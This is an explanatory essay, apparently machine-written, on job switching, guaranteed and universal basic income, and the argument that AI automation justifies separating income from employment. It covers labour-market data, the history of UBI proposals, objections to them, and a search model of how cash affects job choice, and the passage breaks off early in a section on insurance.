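# Automation, Job Switching and the Case for Separating Income from Employment

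## Job switching, guaranteed income and the tie between income and work

Most people of working age live on what a job pays them. In the United States, a job often also provides health insurance and builds up rights to a pension and unemployment benefits, so leaving one risks more than the wage. Guaranteed income, which is regular cash paid to a chosen group or to everyone with no work condition, would loosen this tie between income and work. Its broadest form is universal basic income (UBI), which is paid to every individual regardless of what they earn or own.

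People argue for a guaranteed income on two grounds, often together. The first is that workers stay in jobs that suit them badly because changing jobs is slow, costly or risky. If their income did not depend on their job, they might move more often and find work that suits them better. The second is that if machines, now chiefly artificial intelligence (AI), take over much of the work that people do for pay, wages become a poor way of distributing income, and governments may have to pay people whether or not they work.

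Either argument could hold without the other. Cash could raise job mobility even if machines never replaced anyone, because a cashier with three months' rent in the bank might risk a move that a cashier with no savings would refuse. If automation eliminated a third of all jobs, the case for paying people would rest on their need, and it would stand even if those still in work changed employers as often as before. A trial in which cash led nobody to change jobs would therefore be strong evidence against the first argument but barely weaken the second.

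### How economists measure job switching

Labour-market fluidity is how often workers change jobs or move into and out of work, and how often employers create and destroy jobs. It takes several numbers to describe.

The most direct measure of job switching is the rate of job-to-job transitions, which are moves from one employer to another with little or no time out of work between them. The maximum gap allowed depends on the data, and *The decline in job-to-job flows*, a review by a US Census Bureau researcher, gives one week, one month and three months as common cut-offs. The Philadelphia Fed's *3-Month Moving Average of Average Probability of U.S. Workers* shows that an average of 2.28% of employed people changed employer each month in the three months to February 2026. The underlying series, *employer to employer transition probability*, draws on the government's monthly household survey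 and uses a model that the economists Fujita, Moscarini and Postel-Vinay built to fill in missing answers.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026), which draws on data from employers, put hires in October 2026 at 5.4 million and separations of all kinds at 5.2 million. The separations included 3.3 million quits and 1.6 million layoffs and discharges. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported that month's hires as 3.4% of employment, quits as 2.1% and layoffs as 1%, with layoffs near a historic low.

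Quits and job-to-job transitions are different, though they rise and fall together. The Census Bureau researcher's review found a correlation of 0.98 between them for 2001 to 2011. Someone who resigns to look after a parent has quit without making a job-to-job transition, and someone who loses a job on Friday and starts another on Monday has made a job-to-job transition without quitting.

Job reallocation measures changes in the number of jobs at each workplace. When a café with ten staff replaces a barista who quits, one person has left and another has been hired, but the café still has ten jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) compares each private workplace's headcount at the end of one quarter with its headcount at the end of the next, then totals the gains and losses separately. In the last quarter of 2025, growing and newly opened workplaces added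 7.8 million jobs, or 5.9% of private employment, while shrinking and closing ones lost 7.2 million, or 5.5%. Together, these gains and losses equaled more than a tenth of private employment, but net growth was 0.4%. The gap between gains and losses nearly closed the next quarter, according to the Bureau's *Job gains 7.4 million, losses 7.3 million, during first quarter 2026*.

Employers make 5.4 million hires a month, or some 16 million a quarter, about twice the number of jobs that growing workplaces add. Much of this hiring replaces workers who left. Mohnen and Lee (2026), in *Rising Labor Market Anxiety and Declining Quits*, a post for the Atlanta Fed, cite studies in which replacement hiring accounts for roughly half of all US vacancies. A worker who stays put therefore leaves one fewer opening for somebody else. Mohnen and Lee describe the present market as one of low hiring and low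 firing, and it follows a long decline in US labor market fluidity.

If every worker had the same 2.28% chance of changing jobs each month, the average wait for a move would be 1 ÷ 0.0228, or about 44 months. The median wait would be shorter, about 30 months, because a few people would wait very long. The median time workers had already spent in their current jobs would also be at most 30 months. The actual median is much higher, about 49 months, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median tenure with current employer was 4.1 years in January 2026*.

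This is because some people change jobs often and others hardly ever do. EconoTimes' *Median U.S. Job Tenure Rebounds to 4.1 Years in January 2026* (2026) also reports that 20.6% of workers had been with their employer for a year or less, while median tenure for those aged 55 to 64 was 9.6 years. Bosler and Petrosky-Nadeau, in the San Francisco Fed's *Job-to-Job Transitions in an Evolving Labor Market* (2016), found that monthly job-switching rates in 2012 were about 4% for workers under 21 and 1.7% for those aged 40 to 44. At those rates, the expected wait before a switch is about two years for the younger group and nearly five for the older one.

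### What makes changing jobs hard

Economists call anything that makes changing jobs slow, costly or risky a switching friction. The most obvious is search, since a worker has to find vacancies, apply, interview and then guess what the job is like. Other losses come after the move. A newcomer takes time to get good at the work, and knowledge specific to the old employer, such as its software, its customers and who to ask, is of no use at the new one. Workers who switch usually earn more, though. *The decline in job-to-job flows* puts the usual gain in earnings at 3.5% to 9%, and the median gain for workers under 30 above 10%. These figures cover only people who moved, many of whom had a good offer in hand, so they don't show what workers who stayed would have earned by leaving.

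Law, contracts and geography also make it harder to switch jobs. A worker with a sick child may stay in a job to keep its health insurance, a problem economists call job lock. A non-compete clause in an employment contract bars a departing worker from joining a rival for a set period. Licensing rules keep people out of an occupation until they qualify, and a licence from one state is not always valid in another. Taking a better job in another city may mean selling a house, breaking a lease or asking a partner to quit their job too.

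Workers who quit also risk ending up with no income, even if they go straight to a new employer. Firms often lay off their newest recruits first, as Mohnen and Lee point out, so a worker who switches gives up the protection of seniority, and a lost job is hard to replace when few firms are hiring. They think this fear now holds down quits on top of the shortage of openings, and they note that it can do so even where workers exaggerate the danger. Their evidence is suggestive, because it relates survey respondents' expectations to their job search, and pessimists may differ from optimists in other ways. But the danger is real. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026), more than a third of the people who had lost a job of three years or longer because the employer closed, moved or cut the work were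 still without a job.

Cash helps with only some of these frictions. It can cover a deposit on a flat, a month of searching, a gap in pay or, at greater expense, an insurance premium. It cannot void a non-compete clause or give an electrician a licence. Making it easier to switch jobs and giving people an income are therefore separate policies, and a country could adopt either alone.

### How income depends on a job now

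Wages are the most visible link between income and work, but there are three others. The first is employer health insurance, which is a large link in the United States. The second is benefits that workers earn by contributing, such as public pensions, whose size depends on past earnings, and unemployment insurance, which goes only to people with a recent enough work record. The third is the work condition on welfare. The Earned Income Tax Credit, a large American benefit for low-paid workers, gives nothing to someone with no earnings, and other programmes require recipients to work or prove they are looking for work.

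Decoupling income from employment means that a person's basic income does not depend on holding or seeking a job. Kasy and Lehner, two economists who have helped to run trials of such schemes, set out the case in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026). Their argument is based on the outside option, which is the best alternative a person has if the present arrangement ends. A worker with a decent outside option can refuse bad terms and can bargain for better ones without leaving. Unconditional cash improves that option, while a benefit that requires a job worsens it because anyone who loses the job also loses the benefit.

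Kasy and Lehner argue that a work condition can only make recipients worse off than the same money without one. This follows if people choose what they judge best for themselves, since anyone who wants to work can still do so. The argument covers only recipients, though taxpayers may care a good deal whether recipients work, and the total cost depends on it. Kasy and Lehner also grant that cash alone does not provide the company, standing and daily routine that many people get from a job, so they would pair a UBI with a job guarantee, a public offer of work to anyone who wants it.

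### Five ways of paying people

Schemes that sound alike in political debate differ in who gets the money and in what a pay rise does to it.

| Scheme | Who gets it | Condition | What happens as the person earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Every individual | Citizenship or residence | The payment stays the same; income tax takes some of it back |
| Guaranteed income, as in most pilots | A chosen group, often people on low incomes | None about work | Usually nothing until the programme ends |
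| Negative income tax | People or households below an income threshold | Low income | The payment shrinks by a fixed share of each extra dollar |
| Unemployment insurance | People who have lost a job and have a recent work record | Looking for work and being available for it | The payment shrinks, then stops |
| Wage insurance | Workers who lost a job and took a lower-paid one | Holding the new job | The payment shrinks as the gap to the old wage closes, and ends after a set time |

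A UBI and a negative income tax can leave people with the same amount of money. With a UBI of $1,000 a month and a 25% tax on all earnings, someone who earns *E* a month gains 1,000 − 0.25*E* on balance: $1,000 with no earnings, $500 at $2,000, nothing at $4,000, and a net loss above that. A negative income tax with a $1,000 guarantee that shrinks by 25 cents per dollar earned pays the same amounts up to $4,000, and an ordinary tax can produce the same losses above it. In this sense, as Kasy and Lehner note, only people with low earnings gain on balance from a UBI funded by progressive taxes. The two differ in timing, because a UBI arrives the month after a person quits, with no form to fill in, while a negative income tax can't be paid until someone establishes that the person's income has dropped.

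Unlike the other policies here, unemployment insurance does little to help workers switch out of a bad job. It supports people who are laid off, but American states generally refuse it to those who quit without a reason the state accepts.

### Why cash can change how much people work

Economists split the effect of a payment on work into two parts. The income effect is the change in work caused by being richer, with pay for an extra hour unchanged. The substitution effect is the change in work caused by a rise or fall in pay for an extra hour.

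Two hypothetical workers, Ana and Ben, each earn $200 a week by working 10 hours at $20 an hour. Ana also receives a flat $100 a week whatever she earns. Ben is on a negative income tax with a $200 guarantee that shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar he earns, so he receives $200 − 0.5 × $200 = $100. Both have $300 in total. If each works an eleventh hour, Ana keeps the full $20, but Ben keeps only $10 because his payment falls by $10. Ana may work a little less because she can afford to, which is the income effect. Ben has the same reason to cut his hours, and he also gains only half as much from each hour he works. Any cut he makes beyond Ana's is the substitution effect.

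Most guaranteed-income pilots give people money from outside, as in Ana's case, without a new tax on their earnings. A national UBI would need that tax, and everyone who paid it would take home less from an extra hour of work. A pilot can therefore measure the income effect well and still understate how much a national scheme would reduce work.

### What different kinds of study can show

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the money. With enough people, the two groups start out alike in age, ambition and everything else, so a later difference between them comes from the cash. Detecting a change in job switching takes many people. At 2.28% a month, about 24% of workers would change employer at least once in a year. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 percentage points, so the trial could easily miss a real rise from 24%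 to 28%.

A natural experiment relies on a change that the researchers did not arrange, such as a law that one state passes and its neighbour does not. It can cover whole populations and many years, but researchers must assume that the two places would have changed in the same way without the law, which nobody can fully check. Sometimes no single neighbour is similar enough. To judge a job guarantee in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl, Kasy and Lehner used a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other towns that stands in for the town without the programme.

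A before-and-after comparison has no control group, so it can't separate a pilot's effect from changes in the wider job market. The Philadelphia Fed's measure of job-to-job transitions rose from 2.12% in October 2025 to 2.28% in February 2026, an increase of about 7.5%, with no national guaranteed income in place. A pilot that began paying people in October 2025 could have reported a 7% rise in job switching among them even if the payments had no effect.

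Even a perfect trial cannot show what happens when everyone gets the money. A national scheme might change what employers offer, how many vacancies there are and how high taxes must go, but paying a thousand people in a large city will not. The effects of automation are even harder to test with a trial, because researchers cannot randomly choose which economies lose jobs to AI. They have to rely on employment records, evidence about workers whose jobs vanished in the past, and economic models.

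## The argument from automation to income without a job

People who want governments to pay everyone because of automation seldom state the whole argument. It has five premises:

1. Machines will do much of the work that people now do for pay.
2. New jobs will not replace the lost ones fast enough, or will not pay enough to live on.
3. Wages are how most people get their income.
4. The economy will produce enough to support those who lose their wages.
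5. Cash without a work condition is the best way to share that output.

Few people dispute that most households live on wages. The claims about machines, new jobs and output are empirical forecasts. The last premise, that cash is the best way to share output, is partly moral. Whether cash helps people more than retraining or a public job is an empirical question, but the premise also assumes that people who can't earn a living have a claim on what the economy produces, and that it is fair to pay somebody who could work and prefers not to. Someone who thinks healthy adults should have to look for work could accept every forecast and still reject the conclusion.

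The number of jobs that machines destroy matters less than whether other jobs replace them. Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, predicted that technology would take the jobs of one in three American workers within 12 years, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021). About 157 million Americans had jobs in 2019, so he was predicting a loss of some 4.4 million jobs a year. By comparison, American workplaces that shrink or close already shed about 7 million jobs every quarter. Many of those losses are seasonal, whereas the losses Yang predicted would be permanent. Even so, they would cause mass unemployment only if hiring elsewhere failed to keep up.

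How fast automation eliminates jobs also matters, because displaced workers need time to find new ones. If machines eliminate a million jobs a year, employers create a million others, and each displaced worker takes six months to find one, about 500,000 people are out of work at any time, even though the total number of jobs hasn't fallen. Andrea Nahles, who heads Germany's employment agency, expects AI to eliminate 800,000 German jobs within 15 years and create about as many, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nahles* (2026). That is about 53,000 lost jobs a year. Even if each displaced worker took a year to find another job, this would add about 53,000 people to the unemployed in a country where some 46 million work. If Nahles is right, Germany has a reason to help displaced workers but little reason to pay the whole population.

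### Sixty years of proposals

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) put most of this argument to President Lyndon Johnson in a memorandum. The three revolutions were in weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", the committee's word for computers running automatic machines. According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, published at the time, the text was prepared by the economist Robert Theobald, the science writer Gerald Piel and W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, a civil liberties foundation. The signatories included the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin and the trade unionist Ralph Helstein. In their covering letter, they praised Johnson's new War on Poverty but said it was bound to fall short.

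The committee thought that industry could now produce almost without limit, but that jobs remained the only major way of giving people the money to buy what it made. *A Warning from the Past* reproduces a passage in which the memorandum calls this link between income and jobs "the main brake" on production. The committee proposed an adequate income for every individual "as a matter of right", a demand that Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed* restated in order to attack it. Besides this income, the committee wanted large public works and much more low-cost housing.

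The president's Council of Economic Advisers held instead that more investment and consumer demand would help displaced workers most, according to Commentary's *Automation and the State*. In August 1964 Congress set up a fourteen-member commission to examine the matter. A reviewer for The New York Review of Books wrote that its job was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Its members included the economist Robert Solow and the sociologist Daniel Bell. Unemployment was then 5%, a percentage point above what the Council considered normal.

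*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, sided with the Council in rejecting the prediction of mass joblessness. The commissioners concluded that technology destroyed particular jobs but did not reduce the total amount of work, provided that the government kept demand high enough. They still recommended a floor under family incomes, because many families were poor regardless of automation. They also recommended public jobs for people who could find no others.

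Poverty also drove the best-known American proposals of the next few years. In 1967, Martin Luther King Jr. called for a guaranteed income to abolish poverty, and a version of the idea nearly passed Congress under President Nixon.

Yang brought automation back to the centre of the debate. He proposed paying every US citizen over 18 a "Freedom Dividend" of $1,000 a month, funded by a value-added tax, which taxes the value each company adds to a product.

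By then, Silicon Valley had taken up the idea. In 2016 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator and now chief executive of OpenAI, announced in a blog post plans for a study of basic income. He expected some form of national basic income to arrive as technology eliminated jobs and created new wealth. His 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, that landowners pay a 2.5% annual tax on the value of their land, and that a national fund distribute the proceeds to every adult citizen, partly as shares.

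Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* quotes him in July 2025 as "still … kind of excited about universal basic income". But his emphasis has moved towards ownership. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, lists him as proposing that people own a share of the productivity AI generates.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, wants larger payments. On 17 April 2026 he posted that a "universal HIGH INCOME", paid through federal government checks, was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He added that it would not cause inflation because output would grow far faster than the money supply. The post, which Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* quotes in full, includes no payment amount or tax.

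Ministers have been more cautious. Jason Stockwood, the UK's investment minister, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Britain would have to think about how to "soft-land those industries that go away", and he mentioned "some sort of UBI" alongside lifelong retraining. Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*, took this to mean that the government was considering a UBI. The quoted remarks do not commit the government to one, though Stockwood had earlier suggested a tax on technology companies to fund it.

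Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said in March 2026 that an unconditional basic income could be part of the answer to AI's upheaval of the job market. By October he had dropped the phrase as too loaded but still wanted to examine the concept closely, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*. He expects more employment in the long run, though in different occupations, and wants to tax AI revenue to pay for retraining and rebuilding the job market.

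A journalist asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz about a basic income at the government's digital summit on 2 November. Merz, whose party has always rejected the idea, replied that he had been reserved about it and saw its many drawbacks, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that Germans would have to think about many such matters in the coming years. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) interpreted this as a hint of sympathy. Merz showed at most a willingness to discuss the subject, though even that is new for a Christian Democrat chancellor.

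### Four reasons to pay people

These proposals share a conclusion but rest on different reasons, and evidence that damages one may leave another untouched.

Some supporters see a basic income as insurance against losing a job. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Rogelberg that nobody yet knows how many people AI will put out of work or for how long. Unemployment insurance requires a record of past work, so it can miss the young and the long-term unemployed. A graduate who cannot find a job because software now does the junior tasks has no layoff to report, but may have lost as much to AI as a laid-off accountant.

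The strength of this argument depends on how many workers lose out, for how long, and how many of them existing benefits fail to reach. But insurance normally pays only people who suffer the loss, so it justifies paying everyone only if governments can't identify the losers in time. The size of the payment is also a problem, since $1,000 a month would replace only an eighth of the wages of a programmer who had earned $8,000 a month.

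The 1964 committee was mainly concerned about consumer demand. Martin Ford, the author of *Rise of the Robots*, makes the same argument now. He told Quartz that machines can make everything, "but people have to have money to buy it". Suppose an economy produces goods worth $100, of which workers receive $60 and owners $40. Workers spend everything and owners spend 60% of their share, so consumers buy $84 worth and $16 is left for investment. If automation cuts wages to $30 and raises the owners' share to $70, consumer spending falls to $30 + $42 = $72. Unless investment rises from $16 to $28, some goods go unsold and firms cut production. Transferring $30 from owners to workers would return consumer spending to $84.

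Whether demand weakens depends on what owners do with the money, and during a boom in data centres they may well invest it. Unconditional cash is also not the only remedy for weak demand. Public works or tax cuts for low earners also give money to people who spend it, which is why the Council of Economic Advisers could share the committee's concern about demand but reject its remedy.

Others regard the payment as a dividend on wealth that belongs partly to everyone. Thomas Paine proposed in 1797 that a tax on inherited land should fund a lump sum for each citizen, and Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil revenue since 1982. In *AI, the Future of Work*, written for the Basic Income Earth Network, a campaigning organisation, Mureithi (2026) distinguishes a dividend that gives people a share in AI's gains from a safety net that manages the damage from lost jobs.

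The dividend argument applies even without job loss, but it depends on the moral claim that the public helped create the wealth or is otherwise entitled to it, and on there being large profits to share. Those profits may not come. If competition among AI companies drives prices down to cost, people will gain through cheaper goods and services, and a fund that owns shares in those companies will have little to pay out.

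The last reason is the freedom to refuse or leave a job. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs made the fullest case for it in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). He argues that being free to do something requires the means to do it as well as the right. A cleaner with no savings has the legal right to leave a job with a bullying manager but may not be able to afford to. Van Parijs concludes that justice requires the highest basic income an economy can sustain, paid to people whether or not they work. This argument does not depend on automation, and neither does the practical argument that cash helps people change jobs.

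The reasons also imply different payment amounts. Insurance should depend partly on the lost wage. A dividend is whatever the fund earns, even if that is $50 a month. A payment meant to let people refuse a job has to be enough to live on, which would cost much more.

### Objections to the forecasts

Ryan Bourne, an economist at the libertarian Cato Institute, disputes the argument's first premise. Bourne (2026), in *Debatable*, calls it fruitless to debate a costly new entitlement "to solve a labor-market apocalypse we haven't yet seen". He grants that AI has slowed the hiring of young workers in some industries, but says unemployment has not risen in the occupations most exposed to it. In Germany this autumn, a study by the employment agency's research institute found that AI had eliminated no notable number of jobs so far, according to ntv's *IAB-Studie* (2026). The Bundestag's *Experten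 sehen in Künstlicher Intelligenz keinen „Jobkiller"* (2026) reports that experts told a parliamentary panel, also this autumn, that AI currently changes jobs more than it eliminates them.

Supporters reply that a country should have its safety net in place before a crisis. Marinescu also fears that once it is clear who has gained from AI, the winners will ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems, whereas today most people can still imagine themselves among the losers. This is a good reason to settle the rules early but a weaker one to start paying now, because a UBI costs the same every year whether or not jobs disappear, while a fire insurance premium costs far less than the house it covers. A law that began payments only if employment fell below a set level would address both Marinescu's worry and much of Bourne's.

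A longer historical record supports the sceptics. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Toward Full Employment*, the United States needed 80,000 new jobs a week around 1963 for people entering the workforce and workers displaced by machines. The union leader Walter Reuther compared this to founding "a new DuPont every week". Unemployment fell below 4% by 1966, so either the economy created the jobs or the forecasters had overestimated the need for them.

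Theobald (1968), in *Cybernation and Human Rights*, replied that official figures missed much of the problem. They left out people who had given up looking for work, and counted as employed those who wanted full-time work but could find only part-time jobs. The second group was nearly 4% of the labour force in 1962. He was right about this gap, and unemployment statistics still have it. But a gap of constant size can't explain why the official rate fell. For the 1964 forecast to have been correct, the number of discouraged workers would have had to grow about as fast as official unemployment fell.

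According to Reason, the number of jobs kept rising through 300 years of labour-saving machines. Its example from the AI era is translation. A journalist found in 2023 that automation had lowered prices and raised demand for translation, while translators specialised in legal and medical texts, worked faster with AI or left the trade. Quartz cites economist David Autor's figure that 60% of today's jobs did not exist 80 years ago.

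Those who expect a break with the past answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls AI "a general labor substitute for humans", and Ford argues that it replaces the ability people have always fallen back on. If they are right, the past is a poor guide, because a machine that can also learn the new occupations may fill them before displaced workers do. The translators' experience in 2023 can't settle this, because AI systems have improved greatly since then.

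Bourne's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in what they do least badly, even when somebody else is better at everything. The principle is sound, but Bourne needs the remaining jobs to pay enough to live on, and it doesn't guarantee that. Suppose an AI system that costs $1 an hour can write 10 reports or answer 20 customer calls an hour, while a person can write one report or answer 10 calls. Answering a call takes the machine as long as writing half a report, but takes the person only as long as writing a tenth of one, so the economy produces most when the person answers calls. But the machine can answer 10 calls for 50 cents, so an employer will pay the person no more than 50 cents an hour.

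That wage could rise if computing power were so scarce that an hour of the machine's time cost much more than $1, or if customers paid extra to talk to a human, as Reason expects many will. The strongest objection to the forecast is therefore that machines will stay expensive, or customers will keep preferring people, for longer than supporters of UBI assume. Comparative advantage alone does not rule out the second premise, which is about pay as well as the number of jobs.

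### Objections to the cash

Reason also argues that a universal income would cause the joblessness it is meant to relieve, because a generous payment would let many people who had lost their jobs stay at home instead of finding new ones. The size of the payment matters. Mureithi reports that in the largest American trial, which paid $1,000 a month, recipients worked about 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, a real reduction but far from a mass exit from work. Musk's "high" income could reduce work much more, but no trial has paid anything like it for life.

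Other critics accept that displaced workers need money but would not send it to everyone. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, wrote in 2019 that governments should avoid paying money to the same people they tax. Yang answers that uniform payments carry no stigma and that governments are bad at targeting. He cites a pandemic programme with $46.5 billion for American renters. Eight months later, 89% of the money had not reached anyone.

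Low earners gain on balance from a flat payment funded by an income tax, and a tax on spending like Yang's can have the same effect, although some critics also call such a payment regressive. With $12,000 a year and a 10% tax that sellers pass on in full, someone who spends $30,000 gains $9,000, while someone who spends $200,000 loses $8,000. But if the UBI replaces other benefits, a disabled person who gives up $15,000 worth of care and support for $12,000 in cash is worse off even before paying the tax. Acemoglu calls replacing all other welfare with a UBI a "terrible idea" for this reason. His objection is decisive against that kind of scheme, but not against a UBI that leaves help for the sick and disabled in place.

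Work gives people more than pay. Wildberger made this point in the same month that he endorsed basic income, saying that people can't sit at home watching videos endlessly "without going mad", according to osna.fm. Supporters reply that a payment with no work condition doesn't stop anyone from working, and Mureithi adds that it could support unpaid care and community work, which also gives people a purpose. If machines have already taken the jobs, withholding the cash will not bring back the company and routine that those jobs provided. Wildberger's point is strongest where jobs still exist and people might use the cash to give up work that they would later miss. It is also a reason not to treat cash as a complete policy, which is why Kasy and Lehner would add a job guarantee.

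Another moral objection is that it is unfair for a healthy person to live off other people's work. The philosopher John Rawls gave the debate its standard example when he wrote that those who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves. Van Parijs replied that good jobs are scarce, like land. People who hold them are paid more than it would take to fill the posts, and part of the extra pay comes from luck rather than effort. He argued that taxing this extra pay and sharing it equally gives the surfer an equal share of a scarce resource without taking what workers have earned.

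Many people will find this unconvincing when nurses and bus drivers pay the tax. It becomes easier to accept as machines do more of the work, because the surfer then lives less on other people's labour. The complaint would then come from the machines' owners, who could say that they had paid for the machines. The answer to them would depend on whether the public has a claim on what AI produces.

Critics on the left object that cash payments don't change who holds ownership and power. Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) accepted the Triple Revolution committee's analysis but argued that capitalism could not resolve the conflict between making people depend on jobs for income and eliminating those jobs through rising productivity. Acemoglu, who is not a Marxist, compares UBI to the "bread and circuses" that Roman rulers used to keep the public quiet while denying it economic opportunity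 and political influence. Mureithi supports basic income but warns that technology companies could use it to win acceptance of disruption while keeping the gains.

Altman's shares would partly protect people's income from politics, because a shareholder owns an asset and does not depend on each year's budget. The protection would depend on the terms. If people could sell their shares, those who needed money would soon sell to those who had it, and shares without votes would give the public an income but no say in what the companies do. People would also lose political influence if labour lost its value. Employers and politicians have reason to listen to workers because workers can strike and governments depend on taxing their wages. People who lived on a payment from the state or from a few companies would have only their votes to defend it. The payment would not be a mistake, since they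 would be even weaker without it, but it would not restore the influence they had as workers.

### Public support

Yang said in 2021 that about two-thirds of Americans favoured UBI, citing a poll he did not name. The Pew Research Center found less support in August 2020, when 45% of Americans favoured a federal payment of about $1,000 a month to all adults, whether or not they worked, and 54% opposed it. Adults under 30 favoured it by about two to one. Naming AI as the reason seems to make little difference. When Gallup and Northeastern University asked in 2017 about a UBI to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, 48% favoured it. All these polls predate today's AI systems, so opinion may be quite different now.

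In the European Social Survey of 2016 and 2017, support for a basic income ranged from about a third of respondents in Norway to about four-fifths in Lithuania. Support was generally higher in countries with less generous welfare states.

Using the same European survey, the political scientists Dermont and Weisstanner found in *Automation and the future of the welfare state* (2020) that workers at higher risk of automation were no more likely than others to favour a basic income. If fear of automation drove this support, they should have been keener. But the risk was estimated by occupation, so workers may not have known about it or believed it. They may also have wanted something else, such as protection for the jobs they had.

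## What search theory predicts about cash and job switching

A worker with extra cash might use it to look for a better job, or stop looking because money is less of a worry. Economists analyse such choices with search models, in which workers and employers take time to find each other and nobody sees every job on offer. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) built one in *Basic income and labor supply* to interpret a German trial of basic income.

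### How the model works

In the model, a person is either searching for work or in a job. Everyone receives the same cash payment *b*. People in jobs also receive a wage *w* and job amenities *a*, such as a short commute or flexible hours. Searching workers receive offers at a rate λ, so a λ of 0.5 a month means one offer every two months on average. Each offer has a match quality θ, the value of what that worker would produce in that job. Jobs end at a rate δ.

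When a worker and an employer meet, they bargain over pay and amenities together. Amenities cost the employer money, so the employer keeps θ − *w* − *a*. How much the worker gets depends on bargaining power and on how well off the worker would be without the job.

The worker accepts any offer whose match quality is above a threshold, which serves as a reservation wage. Suppose one offer arrives each month and match quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100. A worker with a threshold of 40 accepts six offers in ten, searches for 1.7 months on average and gets an average match quality of 70. Raising the threshold to 50 lengthens the average search to two months and increases the average match quality to 75.

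Two equations determine the threshold. Let *N* be the value of searching, *J* the value of a job, *r* the rate at which the worker discounts the future, and *u*(income, amenities) the worker's current satisfaction, or utility.

*rN* = *u*(*b*, 0) + λ*G*

*rJ* = *u*(*w* + *b*, *a*) − δ(*J* − *N*)

The left side of each equation is the monthly return from searching or working, like the rent from a house. A searcher gets the utility of living on the cash alone, plus the chance of an offer worth taking. *G* is the average gain from an offer, counting rejected offers as zero. An employed worker gets the utility of the wage, the cash and the amenities, minus the expected loss from the job ending. At the threshold, *J* equals *N*, so the worker is equally well off taking the job or continuing to search.

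### Why cash can make workers choosier

As Bernhard and colleagues point out, standard search models assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone, rich or poor. Under this assumption, the payment adds *b* to the monthly value of searching and *b* to the monthly value of every job. Workers are better off, but the gap between searching and working stays the same, so they accept the same offers and reach the same bargains with employers as before. To predict any effect of cash on job choice, a model needs an income effect, which usually comes from assuming that an extra dollar matters less to people who already have more.

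Bernhard and colleagues illustrate this with a special case in which workers are so impatient that they care only about current utility. Utility is the square root of income, plus amenities, so searching is worth √*b* and a job is worth √(*w* + *b*) + *a*.

The first step is to find how a worker would divide a job's rewards between income and amenities. Shifting a small amount from amenities to income *y* gains 1/(2√*y*) in utility per unit from income and loses 1 from amenities. The gain equals the loss when *y* = 1/4, however good the job is. (The 2025 paper appears to print the exponent in its formula for *y* with the wrong sign, which would give 4.) Since income is the wage plus the cash *b*, the wage must be 1/4 − *b*.

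At the threshold the employer only breaks even, so pay and amenities together equal θ. That leaves amenities of θ + *b* − 1/4. The worker's income of 1/4 contributes 1/2 to utility, so the job is worth θ + *b* + 1/4 in all. Setting this equal to √*b* gives the threshold:

θ = √*b* − *b* − 1/4

| Cash *b* | Utility without a job | Threshold match quality | Wage | Amenities in the threshold job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
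| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.09 | 0.21 | −0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 0.80 | −0.09 | −0.39 | 0.30 |

Negative amenities, meaning conditions worse than having no job, save the employer money, so an employer can break even on a job with negative match quality. As cash rises from 0 to 1/4, workers refuse more of these unpleasant jobs and the threshold rises. Beyond 1/4 the threshold falls, but the wage is then negative. Workers have all the income they want and pay employers for pleasant work, as some people pay to join an archaeological dig.

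The sign of the wage matters because an extra dollar is worth more to someone living on *b* alone than to someone who has *b* and a wage. Extra cash therefore improves life without a job more than life in a paid job, so a worker who was only just willing to take that job now refuses it.

In a later supplement to the paper, Bernhard and colleagues replaced the example with cases in which being out of work has some value of its own, such as free time, and employers hold all the bargaining power. Where income effects exist in those cases, cash again raises the threshold exactly when the least attractive acceptable job pays a positive wage. Bernhard and colleagues (2026) still describe the effect of cash as theoretically ambiguous. But in all these examples, cash makes impatient unemployed workers more selective among ordinary paid jobs, so they search longer and find better matches.

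Patience need not reverse this. Turning down a job offer in the hope of a better one is a gamble, and under common assumptions about utility, richer people are more willing to gamble.

Cash also affects the bargain between worker and employer. In the square-root case with equal bargaining power, when *b* is 0.04, a small increase in cash raises the worker's total of cash, pay and amenities by 1.75 times that amount, because the worker can hold out for more. When *b* is 0.64, the total rises by only 0.81 times the increase, and the employer gains the rest. Researchers who record only the money handed out would miss either result, so Bernhard and colleagues argue that they need to track pay and amenities too.

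### Insurance and reduced need

For people who already have a job, cash both encourages and discourages switching, because it makes a risky move safer but a pay rise less valuable.

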